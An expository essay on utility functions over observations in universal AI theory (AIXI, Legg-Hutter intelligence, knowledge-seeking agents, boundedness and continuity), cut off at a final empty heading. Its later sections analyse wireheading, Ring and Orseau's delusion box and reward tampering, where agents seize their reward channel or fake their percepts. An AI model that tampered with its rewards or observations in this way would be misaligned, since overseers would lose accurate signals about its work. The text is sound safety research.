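# Utility functions over observations for embedded agents

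## What it means to have preferences over observations

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent with that function chooses the actions that maximize the expected number. The definition leaves open what an outcome is. A world utility assigns numbers to histories of the world, so it can depend on facts the agent may never learn, such as how many whales are alive in 2100. An observation utility assigns numbers to the streams of data the agent could receive, so it can depend on how many whales appear on the agent's camera.

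Utility functions over observations are the easy case in the standard mathematical model of an agent, because the model includes a labelled channel through which the agent's observations arrive. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts in. It is made of the same matter as everything around it, and the world can alter, copy or destroy it. Observation utilities are hard to define for such an agent because nothing in physics is labelled as its observations. It is therefore unclear whether the agent can have preferences over what it observes, and whether its intelligence can be measured by how well it satisfies them.

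### Actions, percepts and histories

Legg and Hutter (2007) clearly state the standard model in *Universal Intelligence*. At each time step, the environment sends the agent a percept, and the agent responds with an action. A percept consists of a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and everything else the agent receives. (Legg and Hutter use the word "observation" only for the second part, while other writers use it for the whole percept.) The sequence of actions and percepts is the history. A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each action. In the theory, the agent is its policy, and its inner workings are irrelevant. The environment is also a rule, which takes the history so far and returns probabilities for the next percept.

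One example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, and the percept is the number of heads together with a reward of 0 or 1 dollar. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If instead each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads have probability 0.64 and one head 0.32, so the player should guess 2. A player who does not know the bias therefore needs a policy that depends on the history.

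To find the expected utility of a policy π in an environment μ, take every possible history h, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up:

EU(π) = Σ over h of P(h | π, μ) · U(h)

Suppose the game lasts two rounds, the coins are fair, and U is 1 for any history with at least one correct guess and 0 otherwise. The policy "always guess 1" has expected utility 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75, and "always guess 0" has 1 − (3/4)² = 0.4375. U does not depend on the coins themselves. If a screen replaced them and showed the same numbers with the same probabilities, every history would keep its probability and utility, so an agent with this utility function has no reason to prefer real coins to the screen.

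Reward maximization is a special case in which U sums the rewards in the history. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) covers the more general case, in which the utility function takes the agent's complete sequence of perceptions as input.

### The Solomonoff measure and AIXI

So far the environment μ has been given. A real agent has to guess it from experience, and any finite experience fits infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a question from intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

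The Solomonoff measure turns this preference into arithmetic. Fix a universal computer (the "reference machine") and consider every program it can run. A program of length l bits gets the weight 2^(−l), which is the chance of writing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The measure of a string x is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ over programs p whose output begins with x of 2^(−l(p))

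Say that the data so far are 0101 and that only two programs reproduce them, one of 3 bits that continues with 0 and one of 5 bits that continues with 1. Their weights are 0.125 and 0.03125, so the prediction for the next bit is 0 with probability 0.8. (In reality there are infinitely many such programs, nearly all of them long and so nearly weightless.)

No computer can calculate M exactly, because it would have to know which programs output x. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight whenever x appears. The running total never falls and it converges on M(x), but no one can tell at any point how far it is from M(x). Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call such a function "lower semicomputable"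 in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

An agent needs a version of this prior that allows for its own actions. The programs now take the actions as input, and each must output the percept for step t after reading only the actions up to step t. Call the resulting mixture ξ. Hutter's AIXI is the agent that maximizes expected reward under ξ. With a final step m, its choice at step t is

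a_t = argmax over a_t, Σ over e_t, …, max over a_m, Σ over e_m of (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

where a, e and r stand for actions, percepts and rewards. The formula describes a search through a tree of possible futures. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum supposes that AIXI will also choose the best action at that later step. Learning needs no separate rule. The actual past is part of the argument of ξ, so an environment that made the past improbable contributes little to the total.

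AIXI is incomputable because ξ is, and Legg and Hutter add that the search would be infeasible even if ξ were computable. AIXI serves as a definition of ideal behavior. It also shows that an agent can have a utility function over observations, since its utility is a sum of entries in its own percepts, which is clear once the channel carrying those entries is labelled.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

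The same machinery gives a score for agents other than AIXI. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and formalize each part of it. The goals come in through the reward. The environments are all the computable ones in which total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The intelligence of π is then

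Υ(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

A case with only two environments shows how the weights work.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| μ₂ | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.125 × 1 + 0.03125 × 0 = 0.125. Agent B scores 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1 = 0.09375. A is rated more intelligent because μ₂, the world where it fails completely, is more complex and so gets less weight. B has the higher plain average (0.75 against 0.5). If μ₂ had a complexity of 4 bits, the agents would tie, and at 3 bits B would win.

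A weakness of this measure is that complexity depends on the reference machine. On a machine where μ₁ took 5 bits and μ₂ took 3, A would score about 0.031 and B about 0.141, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, concede that changing the machine can change which agent ranks higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple, but possibly large for agents less complex than the machine itself.

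The full sum has infinitely many terms and is incomputable, so Υ is a definition of intelligence, not a practical test. It still ranks some agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one environment of small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. AIXI gets the highest possible score, because Υ(π) equals the expected reward of π under the mixture ξ, which is what AIXI maximizes.

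### Outside the world and inside it

AIXI is called a Cartesian agent after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating him. Nothing that happens in the game can overwrite his policy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise without this separation, calls the player Alexei. For Alexei, the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold this game and every other game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself. The survey contrasts him with Emmy, who "is playing real life". Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She has to reason about herself because her world contains her. She is made of parts that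 can break or change, and she has no well-defined input and output channels.

Research on embedded versions of AIXI has mostly addressed the first two of Emmy's troubles. AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate in the way described above. AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. One known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines which may themselves consult the same device. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used it to build a variant of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this variant, but consider its assumption of unbounded computation a serious limitation. They also study their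 own variant, "joint AIXI", which uses a single universal distribution over both actions and percepts, so the agent has to explain its own actions as well as what it perceives.

Both variants still start from a history of actions and percepts, which assumes that someone has decided which events are the percepts. Nobody has decided this for Emmy. Suppose that she is a robot with a camera. Light strikes the lens, charge builds up in the sensor, a chip writes numbers to memory, and a program reads the numbers. Any of these events could count as the percept. An engineer would pick one, but a complete physical description of the robot and its surroundings would not contain that choice. A second robot with the same program makes the problem worse. *Embedded Agency* notes that a world sufficiently larger than the agent might contain copies of it, and that copies destroy any well-defined channel.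 An observation utility needs one history as its input, but the physical description may contain many or none.

### "UDT-AIXI"

The sharpest version of this question comes from a LessWrong comment thread under Rob Bensinger's post *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013). The post is about naturalized induction, which is inductive inference by a reasoner that counts its own computations among the processes in the world. Bensinger argued that such a reasoner needs bridge hypotheses, which match physical events to its percepts.

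Some commenters doubted this and pointed to updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the policy that is best by its prior, without first updating on what it has seen. UDT is attractive here because it does not need a predefined channel. The agent considers programs that describe entire worlds, including itself, and works out how each world would go if its own algorithm followed one policy or another.

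One commenter then proposed a perception module that counts paperclips, with a utility function that depends on the module's output and heavy penalties for any world in which something has tampered with the module. Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote as cousin_it, saw three difficulties. A utility function in UDT is supposed to be a closed mathematical formula, and such a formula has no free variable that points to "perception". To put one in, somebody would have to supply a mathematical model of how agents come by their perceptions, and that model would have to say what happens to the probabilities when, for instance, the perception module gets copied only if it wins a lottery. And even with the right model in hand Slepnev would not build an AI on this plan, since it might hijack the inputs of its perception module instead of doing useful work. (Legg and Hutter had made a related remark in 2006: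 give the agent complete control over its rewards and their framework becomes meaningless, because the perfect agent would just award itself the maximum for ever.)

The last of these is a reason not to build such an agent. The other two are reasons to doubt that anyone can define one, but Slepnev wanted a definition anyway. He wrote that he would be "really interested" in a UDT-like agent with a utility function over perceptions. Vladimir Nesov had called this hypothetical agent "UDT-AIXI", and he and Slepnev had spent some time looking for a good definition without finding one.

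An earlier forum discussion shows roughly where the search for such a utility function stalled. The proposal was to take a universal prior over world-programs, keep the worlds where the agent's choice of policy affects what happens, and score each world by the reward the agent receives there. But a single world may contain several instances of the agent, which follow the same policy and receive different percepts and rewards. The proposal doesn't assign a utility to such a world.

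In March 2014 Vanessa Kosoy, who then posted as Squark, replied to Slepnev in one line that her model of naturalized induction allowed it, and linked to her post *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014). The post starts from the Legg-Hutter measure, calls the formalism "inherently Cartesian", and proposes a replacement built on UDT.

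## Utility functions over whole histories, and when they are well defined

An observation utility can be any function u of the history a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and AIXI's sum of rewards is only one example. A more general reward sum uses a discount γ_t ≥ 0 for each time step t, chosen so that all the discounts together have a finite sum:

u(h) = γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

If γ_t is 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, this is the sum in the AIXI formula. If γ_t is 2^(−t), every future step counts, but each counts half as much as the one before.

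Many preferences don't fit this form. The two-round coin game had a utility of 1 for at least one correct guess. No fixed reward per correct guess reproduces this utility, because a correct second guess adds 1 after a wrong first guess and nothing after a correct one.

### AIXI without rewards

Writing down the general agent only requires replacing r_t + … + r_m in the AIXI formula with u(h). Anja Heinisch did this in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012) and pointed out that any reward scheme can be rewritten as a utility function. In her view, this makes the designer's job strictly harder, because the designer has to specify u before the agent starts and can't hand out rewards along the way.

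In Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), u assigns each finite history a number between 0 and 1, and a discount with a finite sum weights these numbers over time. Laurent Orseau's "utility agent" replaces the reward with a bounded function of the history. *AIXIjs* (2017) bases a software demonstration on this agent. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter credit Hibbard, Orseau and Alex Mennen with early suggestions, but believe their own treatment of a general class of utility functions is the first rigorous one.

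In Mennen's version (2012), which resembles an earlier one by Nick Hay (2005), the utility function takes as input the program that computes the environment, so it is a world utility. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) also uses a world utility, defined on histories of states. That utility function belongs to the designer, and the agent need not represent it.

For a Cartesian agent, a utility function over worlds can be replaced by one over observation histories. Suppose an agent has seen a thousand paperclips and only two programs fit its history h. In the first, which is 3 bits long, the paperclips exist and the world is worth 1. The second, which is 5 bits long, only displays pictures of paperclips and is worth 0. Their weights are 2^-3 = 0.125 and 2^-5 = 0.03125, so the expected world utility given h is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.03125) = 0.8. With the prior fixed,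 this number depends only on h, so we can set u(h) = 0.8. Defining u this way for every history gives an observation utility that leads to the same behavior. This requires every program to have a labelled output channel, since otherwise we couldn't tell which programs fit the history.

### Agents that seek knowledge

The best-known observation utility without a reward is a preference for learning. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, described an agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" that needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world. The simplest version measures surprise. If ξ(h) is the probability that the agent's prior gave to the percepts in h, given its actions, then

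u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

A percept that the agent expected with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits, and a percept it was sure of adds nothing. A percept's value here depends on the history before it, so the same flash of light may be worth a lot the first time and almost nothing the hundredth.

Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that this agent is drawn to noise. Suppose opening a door would tell the agent which of two equally likely worlds it is in, while a screen shows one of four pictures at random. The door gives 1 bit of surprise once, but the screen gives 2 bits every time, so the agent watches the screen forever and never learns which world it is in.

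Orseau et al. (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain, which measures how far the agent's beliefs about the environment have moved. Write w(ν) for the prior probability of environment ν and w(ν | h) for its probability after history h. Then

u(h) = Σ over ν of w(ν | h) · log₂ [w(ν | h) / w(ν)]

Opening the door now earns 1 bit and watching the screen earns 0. Orseau et al. proved that this agent does not count noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. AIXI in general does not learn to do this, because it explores too little.

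So observation utilities can express much more than reward, but they can also fail in three ways to give the agent a usable basis for choosing actions.

### Boundedness

Peter de Blanc, in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that an agent with a Solomonoff-like prior cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility function is unbounded. His premises are:

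- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment.
- Some computable function takes the description of such an environment and returns a positive lower bound on its probability. (The weights 2^(−l) pass this test.)
- Utility depends on the complete, infinite sequence of percepts and on nothing else.
- However high a level one names, a program can find a finite string of percepts, consistent with everything the agent has seen so far, that guarantees a utility above it. Any computable utility function that stays unbounded on the agent's possible futures satisfies this.

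If the utility function is unbounded above in this sense, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility. If it is also unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

To see why, let u be the number of paperclips the agent sees before the first blank frame (and 0 if there never is one). Some environments show exactly N paperclips whatever the agent does. The length of a program for such an environment depends on how hard N is to describe, and a very large N can have a short description. If a program needs 30 bits for N = 2^1000, it contributes about 2^1000 × 2^(−30) = 2^970 to the expected utility. A slightly longer program can produce a vastly larger N. The largest number that programs of a given length can output grows faster than any computable function, so a prior that satisfies the second premise cannot shrink fast enough to compensate. The expected utility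 therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1, and because these environments ignore the agent's actions, it diverges for every policy.

De Blanc thought the simplest solution was a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges. His other options were to consider fewer environments, or to use an uncomputable utility function such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, which is unbounded but still gives every policy a finite expected utility. He also considered dropping the premise that only percepts matter, though he suspected that his argument might extend to some other utility functions. He called that premise perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their friends and not about the friends.

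Heinisch kept unbounded utility by restricting the histories instead. With 2 actions, 3 percepts and 10 steps there are 6¹⁰ histories, about 60 million, so one of them has the highest utility and every expectation is finite. But the interaction must have a last step, and she herself considered this finite horizon a very problematic assumption. For infinite cases she suggested taking utilities from the Levi-Civita field, a number system with infinite and infinitesimal members. This could represent the preferences of a man she met, who assigned infinite negative utility to every moment at which he isn't alive. The expected utility of de Blanc's agent would still be undefined, because its sum has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and so has no limit in that system either.

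Boundedness has a drawback. An agent with u = 1 − 2^(−N) for N paperclips cares less about all the paperclips after the tenth, taken together, than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of going from the worst outcome to the best. Most later work on these agents, including Kosoy's, uses bounded utility functions despite this.

### Continuity

An agent with a bounded utility function can still end up with the worst outcome. Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* describes a version of the procrastination paradox in a universe called "buttonverse", where an agent can press a button at any time step. Its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. At every step it loses nothing by waiting, because it can press the button later, so it always waits. Each decision looks rational, but the agent never presses the button and gets 0.

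Kosoy blames the utility function. Write a history as a binary sequence with a 1 wherever the agent presses. Pressing once, at step 1, 2 or 3, gives

h₁ = 1000…, h₂ = 0100…, h₃ = 0010…

and so on. These histories converge to 0000…, because whichever position one looks at, it is 0 in all but one of them. Every h_n has utility 1, and the history they converge to has utility 0.

The proposed remedy is to allow only upper semicontinuous utility functions. If histories h_n converge to h, then u(h) must be at least the upper limit (lim sup) of u(h_n), so utility can jump up at the limit but not down. Kosoy's utility functions are defined over whole universes, which the post encodes as binary sequences, but the condition also applies to sequences of actions and percepts.

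Kosoy claims, without giving a proof, that this resolves the paradox in the precise form Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in 2013. In a deterministic world, the core of the argument is short. Suppose the best possible utility is 1 and the agent never takes a step that puts it out of reach. Then for each time t there is a complete history g_t that agrees with events up to t and has utility 1. The histories g_t converge to the actual history, so by upper semicontinuity the actual history has utility at least 1. Waiting is therefore safe for such an agent, provided the best outcome remains available.

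Upper semicontinuity allows the goal "never press the button" but rules out "press it eventually, no matter when". This seems restrictive, since a person might want somebody to prove a theorem some day and not mind when. Adding a slight preference for pressing earlier isn't enough to make the second goal upper semicontinuous. If never pressing has utility 0, the utility of pressing at step n must approach 0 as n grows. It can decline slowly, as 0.999^n does, but it can't level off at a positive value such as 0.5.

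When the numbers of actions and percepts are finite, full continuity, with no jumps in either direction, amounts to a general form of discounting. For any tolerance ε, there is a time T after which nothing can change the utility by more than ε. Hibbard's utilities have this property because two histories that agree up to T can differ in utility by at most the sum of the later discounts. Kosoy notes that all computable utility functions have it too.

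In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and no reward at any other time. No optimal policy exists, because acting one step later is always better, but never acting earns nothing. This is a more serious problem than in buttonverse, where a good policy exists (press now) but the agent fails to find it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy always exists if the utility function is continuous.

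### Histories that stop

Their theorem also covers histories that end, which a universal prior makes unavoidable. Take the data 0101 again, with a 3-bit program that continues with 0 and a 5-bit program that continues with 1. Add a 4-bit program that prints 0101 and then runs for ever without printing anything more. Now M(0101) is 0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.0625 = 0.21875, but M(01010) and M(01011) add up to only 0.15625. The missing 0.0625 is the semimeasure loss:

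L(x) = M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1)

In this example it is 2/7 of M(0101). Nobody can remove such programs from the sum, for the same reason that nobody can compute M exactly.

Solomonoff's solution was to normalize by ignoring the silent program and rescaling the rest, so the next bit is 0 with probability 0.8, as before. Leike and Hutter report that the normalized prior predicts just as well, and they show what can go wrong without normalization. In their example, two environments are equally likely, and the history may end after either of two actions. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β produces percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both. Only α can reveal which environment the agent is in. But the unnormalized surprise is 0.1 × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43 bits for α and 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits for β, so an agent that seeks surprise picks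 β. After normalization, α is worth 1 bit and β is worth 0.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that there is one canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, and they examine two alternatives. One is to interpret the loss as a chance of death, so that the history ends after 0101 with probability 2/7. The agent then needs a utility for every finite history as well as every infinite one. Standard AIXI already has these utilities, because an agent that dies keeps the discounted rewards it has collected and gets nothing more, which is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied this interpretation in 2016 and found that agents whose rewards are all negative become suicidal, since death's reward of 0 is higher than any reward they could get by staying alive.

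The other reading is ignorance. The silent program has merely run out of predictions, and its 2/7 could belong to any continuation. The probability that the next bit is 0 then lies somewhere between 4/7 and 6/7. On this view the prior stands for a whole set of probability distributions, as in the theory of imprecise probability (which Kosoy later built into a theory of embedded agents). To get a single number out of this set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a prior ν and a non-negative u it is

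∫ from 0 to ∞ of ν(u ≥ b) db

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν guarantees to the histories with a utility of at least b. This equals the expected utility under the least favorable distribution in the set. If u is 1 when the next bit is 0 and 0 otherwise, the Choquet value is 4/7.

The two readings are closely related. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value is an ordinary expected utility in which each finite history gets the utility of its worst infinite continuation. If no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, so the Choquet value of the discounted rewards equals the standard AIXI value. We therefore can't tell from standard AIXI which reading its designer intended. The death reading is more general, though, because it lets a designer give a finite history a utility unrelated to those of its continuations.

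In return, the ignorance reading has better computability. If a program can approximate u from below, then one can also approximate from below the best Choquet value that any policy achieves. Under the death reading this can fail, for instance with discounted rewards that may be negative. Utilities that can be approximated from below need not be continuous, although Wyeth and Hutter's statement of the theorem mistakenly says they are. The button utility is a counterexample, because it is discontinuous but a program can approximate it from below by outputting 0 until a press occurs and 1 from then on. The result about approximating the best value still holds, but the existence of an optimal policy needs continuity as a separate assumption.

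Even if a program can approximate each action's value from below, an agent can't use these estimates to be sure which action is best, because an action with a lower estimate now may later overtake one with a higher estimate. Leike and Hutter proved that for knowledge-seeking agents and any margin ε, some program converges on a policy within ε of the best, although nobody can tell when it has finished converging. For exactly optimal policies, they proved only a weaker bound, one level higher in the hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

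Neither reading has much philosophical support so far. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### A perilous environment

One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples illustrates the choice of reading. At each step t, the agent takes action 1 or action 2 and gets a reward equal to that number, discounted by 2^(−t), but action 2 ends the history with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 survives t steps with probability 2^(−t), so under the death reading it expects only 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3 and should take action 1 instead.

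Under the ignorance reading, it should not. This environment has no reward of 0, so the worst continuation after a silence is a reward of 1 forever. Wyeth and Hutter say only that the risky policy's Choquet value, V, is above 2/3, but it can be calculated exactly. The first risky action leads with equal probability to silence, worth 1 in total, or to a discounted reward of 1 followed by the same game at half the stakes. So V = ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 + V/2), which gives V = 4/3, more than the 1 that the safe policy earns.

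The rest of this example is an extension of theirs, with its own arithmetic. Return to the death reading and add a fixed bonus d to the utility of every history that ends. Consider an agent that plays safe for n steps and takes the risk at every step after that. The safe steps earn 1 − 2^(−n). What follows is the always-risky game at 2^(−n) of the original stakes, worth ⅔ · 2^(−n). Death is certain sooner or later, so the agent also collects d. Altogether the policy is worth

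1 + d − ⅓ · 2^(−n)

| Safe steps before the first risk | Value with no bonus | Value with d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 1.017 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.090 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 1.0997 |
| Never takes the risk | 1 | 1 |

If d is above 0, the agent always does better by taking one more safe step before the risk, but it forfeits the bonus if it plays safe forever. Every policy is worth less than 1 + d, because the agent can collect the full 1 in rewards only if it never takes the risk, and the full bonus only if it does. Some policies come arbitrarily close to 1 + d, so none is optimal. The utility function is bounded but not upper semicontinuous, because histories that end in death after n safe steps have utilities that approach 1 + d as n grows, while the endless safe history they converge to has utility 1. If d is at or below 0, always playing safe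 is optimal.

Discounting the bonus also works. If death at step t adds d · 2^(−t), the utility function is continuous and an optimal policy exists. Always taking the risk is now worth (2 + d)/3, so the agent should always play safe if d is below 1 and always take the risk if d is above 1.

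## Why an agent that values its observations may falsify them

Suppose a robot has to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. It can read a thermometer, and its owner can press a button that sends it a reward. The designer could build the robot as a reward maximizer, which tries to make the reward signal as high as possible. The designer could instead give it a fixed utility function over its percepts that assigns a high value to every history in which the thermometer reads 20. A third option is a world utility, which depends on the temperature of the greenhouse, whatever the thermometer reads.

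As long as the owner and the thermometer are reliable, all these robots do the same work. They behave differently once they can interfere with the button or the thermometer. The reward maximizer can press the button itself. The robot that values thermometer readings gains nothing from the button, but it can stand the thermometer in a cup of warm water. The robot with the world utility gains nothing from either action, because neither warms the greenhouse.

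The cup of water is a case of self-delusion. This kind of behavior is commonly called wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. Some utility functions over histories give a Cartesian agent no reason to falsify anything, so such an agent can be safe without a world utility. For an embedded agent, it is much closer to the truth that valuing observations is a mistake and that only an agent with a world utility is safe.

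### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied self-delusion in agents modelled on AIXI. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which stands between the inner environment and the agent. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The agent sends out an ordinary action together with a short program.
2. The inner environment reads only the ordinary action and produces a percept.
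3. The box runs the program on that percept.
4. The agent receives whatever the program returns.

At first the program returns its input unchanged, so the box has no effect. The agent doesn't know in advance that there is a box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign a high probability, P(DB), to the box's existence. They then ask which of four agents would use it.

A reward maximizer would falsify its observations if it had a delusion box, because it could program the box to return a reward of 1 at every step. If P(DB) is the probability it assigns to having a box, trying this is worth at least P(DB). If it leaves the box alone, it gets some average reward r̄ in worlds that have a box and at most 1 in worlds that don't, so leaving the box alone is worth at most 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when P(DB) passes 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold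 is about 0.67 for an agent that averages 0.5 without using the box, and about 0.91 for one that averages 0.9. The agent can let the rest of its percept through unchanged, so it still observes the world apart from its true reward.

A goal-seeking agent has a goal that depends only on its percepts, and in this model the goal's value halves with each step of delay. If three percepts in a row would satisfy the goal and getting them honestly takes ten actions, faking them is worth at least P(DB)/8, while getting them honestly is worth at most 1/1024. The agent therefore prefers faking whenever P(DB) is above 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each percept it predicts correctly, also uses the box, because it would make many errors in a complex world but makes none when the box always shows the same thing. Both agents have to overwrite their percepts, so they can no longer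 observe the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers histories that its prior made improbable, is the exception. Suppose four equally likely environments fit its history so far, and all four contain a box. If the agent programs the box to show zeros, it would see zeros in all four environments, so it learns nothing. If it looks at the inner environment instead, and each of the four would show something different, one observation rules out three of them. Orseau told Luke Muehlhauser in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its own input because it already knows what it is introducing.

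Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" backed by "arguments" because they don't have rigorous proofs for all of them. The statement about knowledge-seeking covers an agent that already knows the true environment, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Orseau conceded in the interview that the original agent's attraction to noise could well count as self-delusion.

Ring and Orseau concluded that the other agents are "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value". In the interview, Orseau suggested that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking its observations.

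### Replacing the reward with a utility function

According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before the delusion box was proposed that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and would then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed replacing the reward channel with a utility function over histories. He calls the resulting agent an observation-utility maximizer. He argues that a reward maximizer cares about the rewards it will receive, so it has a reason to predict its rewarder and, if it can, manipulate him. An observation-utility maximizer instead evaluates possible futures itself, using its current utility function. If it considers changing that function so that everything scores 1, it still rates the resulting future with the current function. That future usually scores poorly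 because nobody would be left pursuing the original goal.

Hibbard objected that any such agent can be rewritten as a reward maximizer by setting the last reward equal to the utility of the whole history and all earlier rewards to 0. The two agents then maximize the same number. Dewey replied that rewards in AIXI's framework come from the environment as part of the percept, so nobody can define them to equal something else. Dewey's argument is stronger because, although the formulas match, a person who gives rewards by pressing a button can change his mind or be threatened, while the utility function is fixed.

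Dewey also described value learners, which have a probability distribution over utility functions and update it based on their history. A designer who can't write down the right function may still be able to say what would count as evidence for it.

None of this deals with the cup of warm water. A robot with a fixed utility function over thermometer readings has no reason to change the function and every reason to change the readings. Later formal work on reward tampering keeps these problems apart. An agent may tamper with the function that computes its reward, with the feedback that trains this function, or with the function's input. Having the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now, much as Dewey's agent does, removes the incentive to alter the function. The delusion box is a case of tampering with the input, and it needs a different remedy. (An agent can also do badly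 without tampering at all. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that gets rewards for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to drive in circles.)

### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard's remedy, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history. Out of all the programs q in some language, it picks the one that maximizes

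P(h | q) · 2^(−l(q))

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would respond to the agent's actions with the percepts it has actually received, and l(q) is the program's length in bits. The agent then evaluates its utility function on the model. In the greenhouse, it would find the variable in q that stands for the air temperature, work out which values this variable could have had given the history, and average the utility over them. If the robot has learned that thermometers in warm water read too high, its model contains the water as well as the air, and the cup does nothing for its utility.

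The proposal makes several assumptions. The designers must describe what they want in advance, in terms the agent can match to structures in a model that it hasn't learned yet. Hibbard accepts that this builds in assumptions about the environment and won't work in arbitrary ones, though he expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world. (How to describe the goal without knowing what the model will be made of is a problem for world utilities in general.)

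The model must also be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard plays this down because an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), he treats an inaccurate model as a real risk. The agent learns its model from a limited history with limited computing power, so the utility it computes only approximates what the designers intended, and the difference could cause behavior they didn't want.

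That paper also describes an agent that models its own calculations of value so it can predict the benefit of, say, more computing power. This makes the definition circular, because the utility depends on the model, the model depends on the recorded values, and the recorded values depend on the utility. Hibbard breaks the circle by taking the model from an earlier time step. But the agent picks the action with the highest predicted value, and the definition doesn't seem to distinguish a change that helps the agent earn more utility from one that corrupts the calculation.

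Mennen's *A Utility-Maximizing Varient of AIXI* (2012) describes an agent that averages its world utility over every program that fits its history, rather than relying on a single model. Suppose the greenhouse has an unlabelled switch. In one program the switch turns on a backup heater, and in another it only makes the thermometer read 20. If the first program has a probability of 0.51 and the second 0.49, Hibbard's agent acts only on the first and values the switch at 1. Mennen's agent values it at 0.51, so it would rather repair the main heater if that works 80% of the time.

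### An observation utility that doesn't reward delusion

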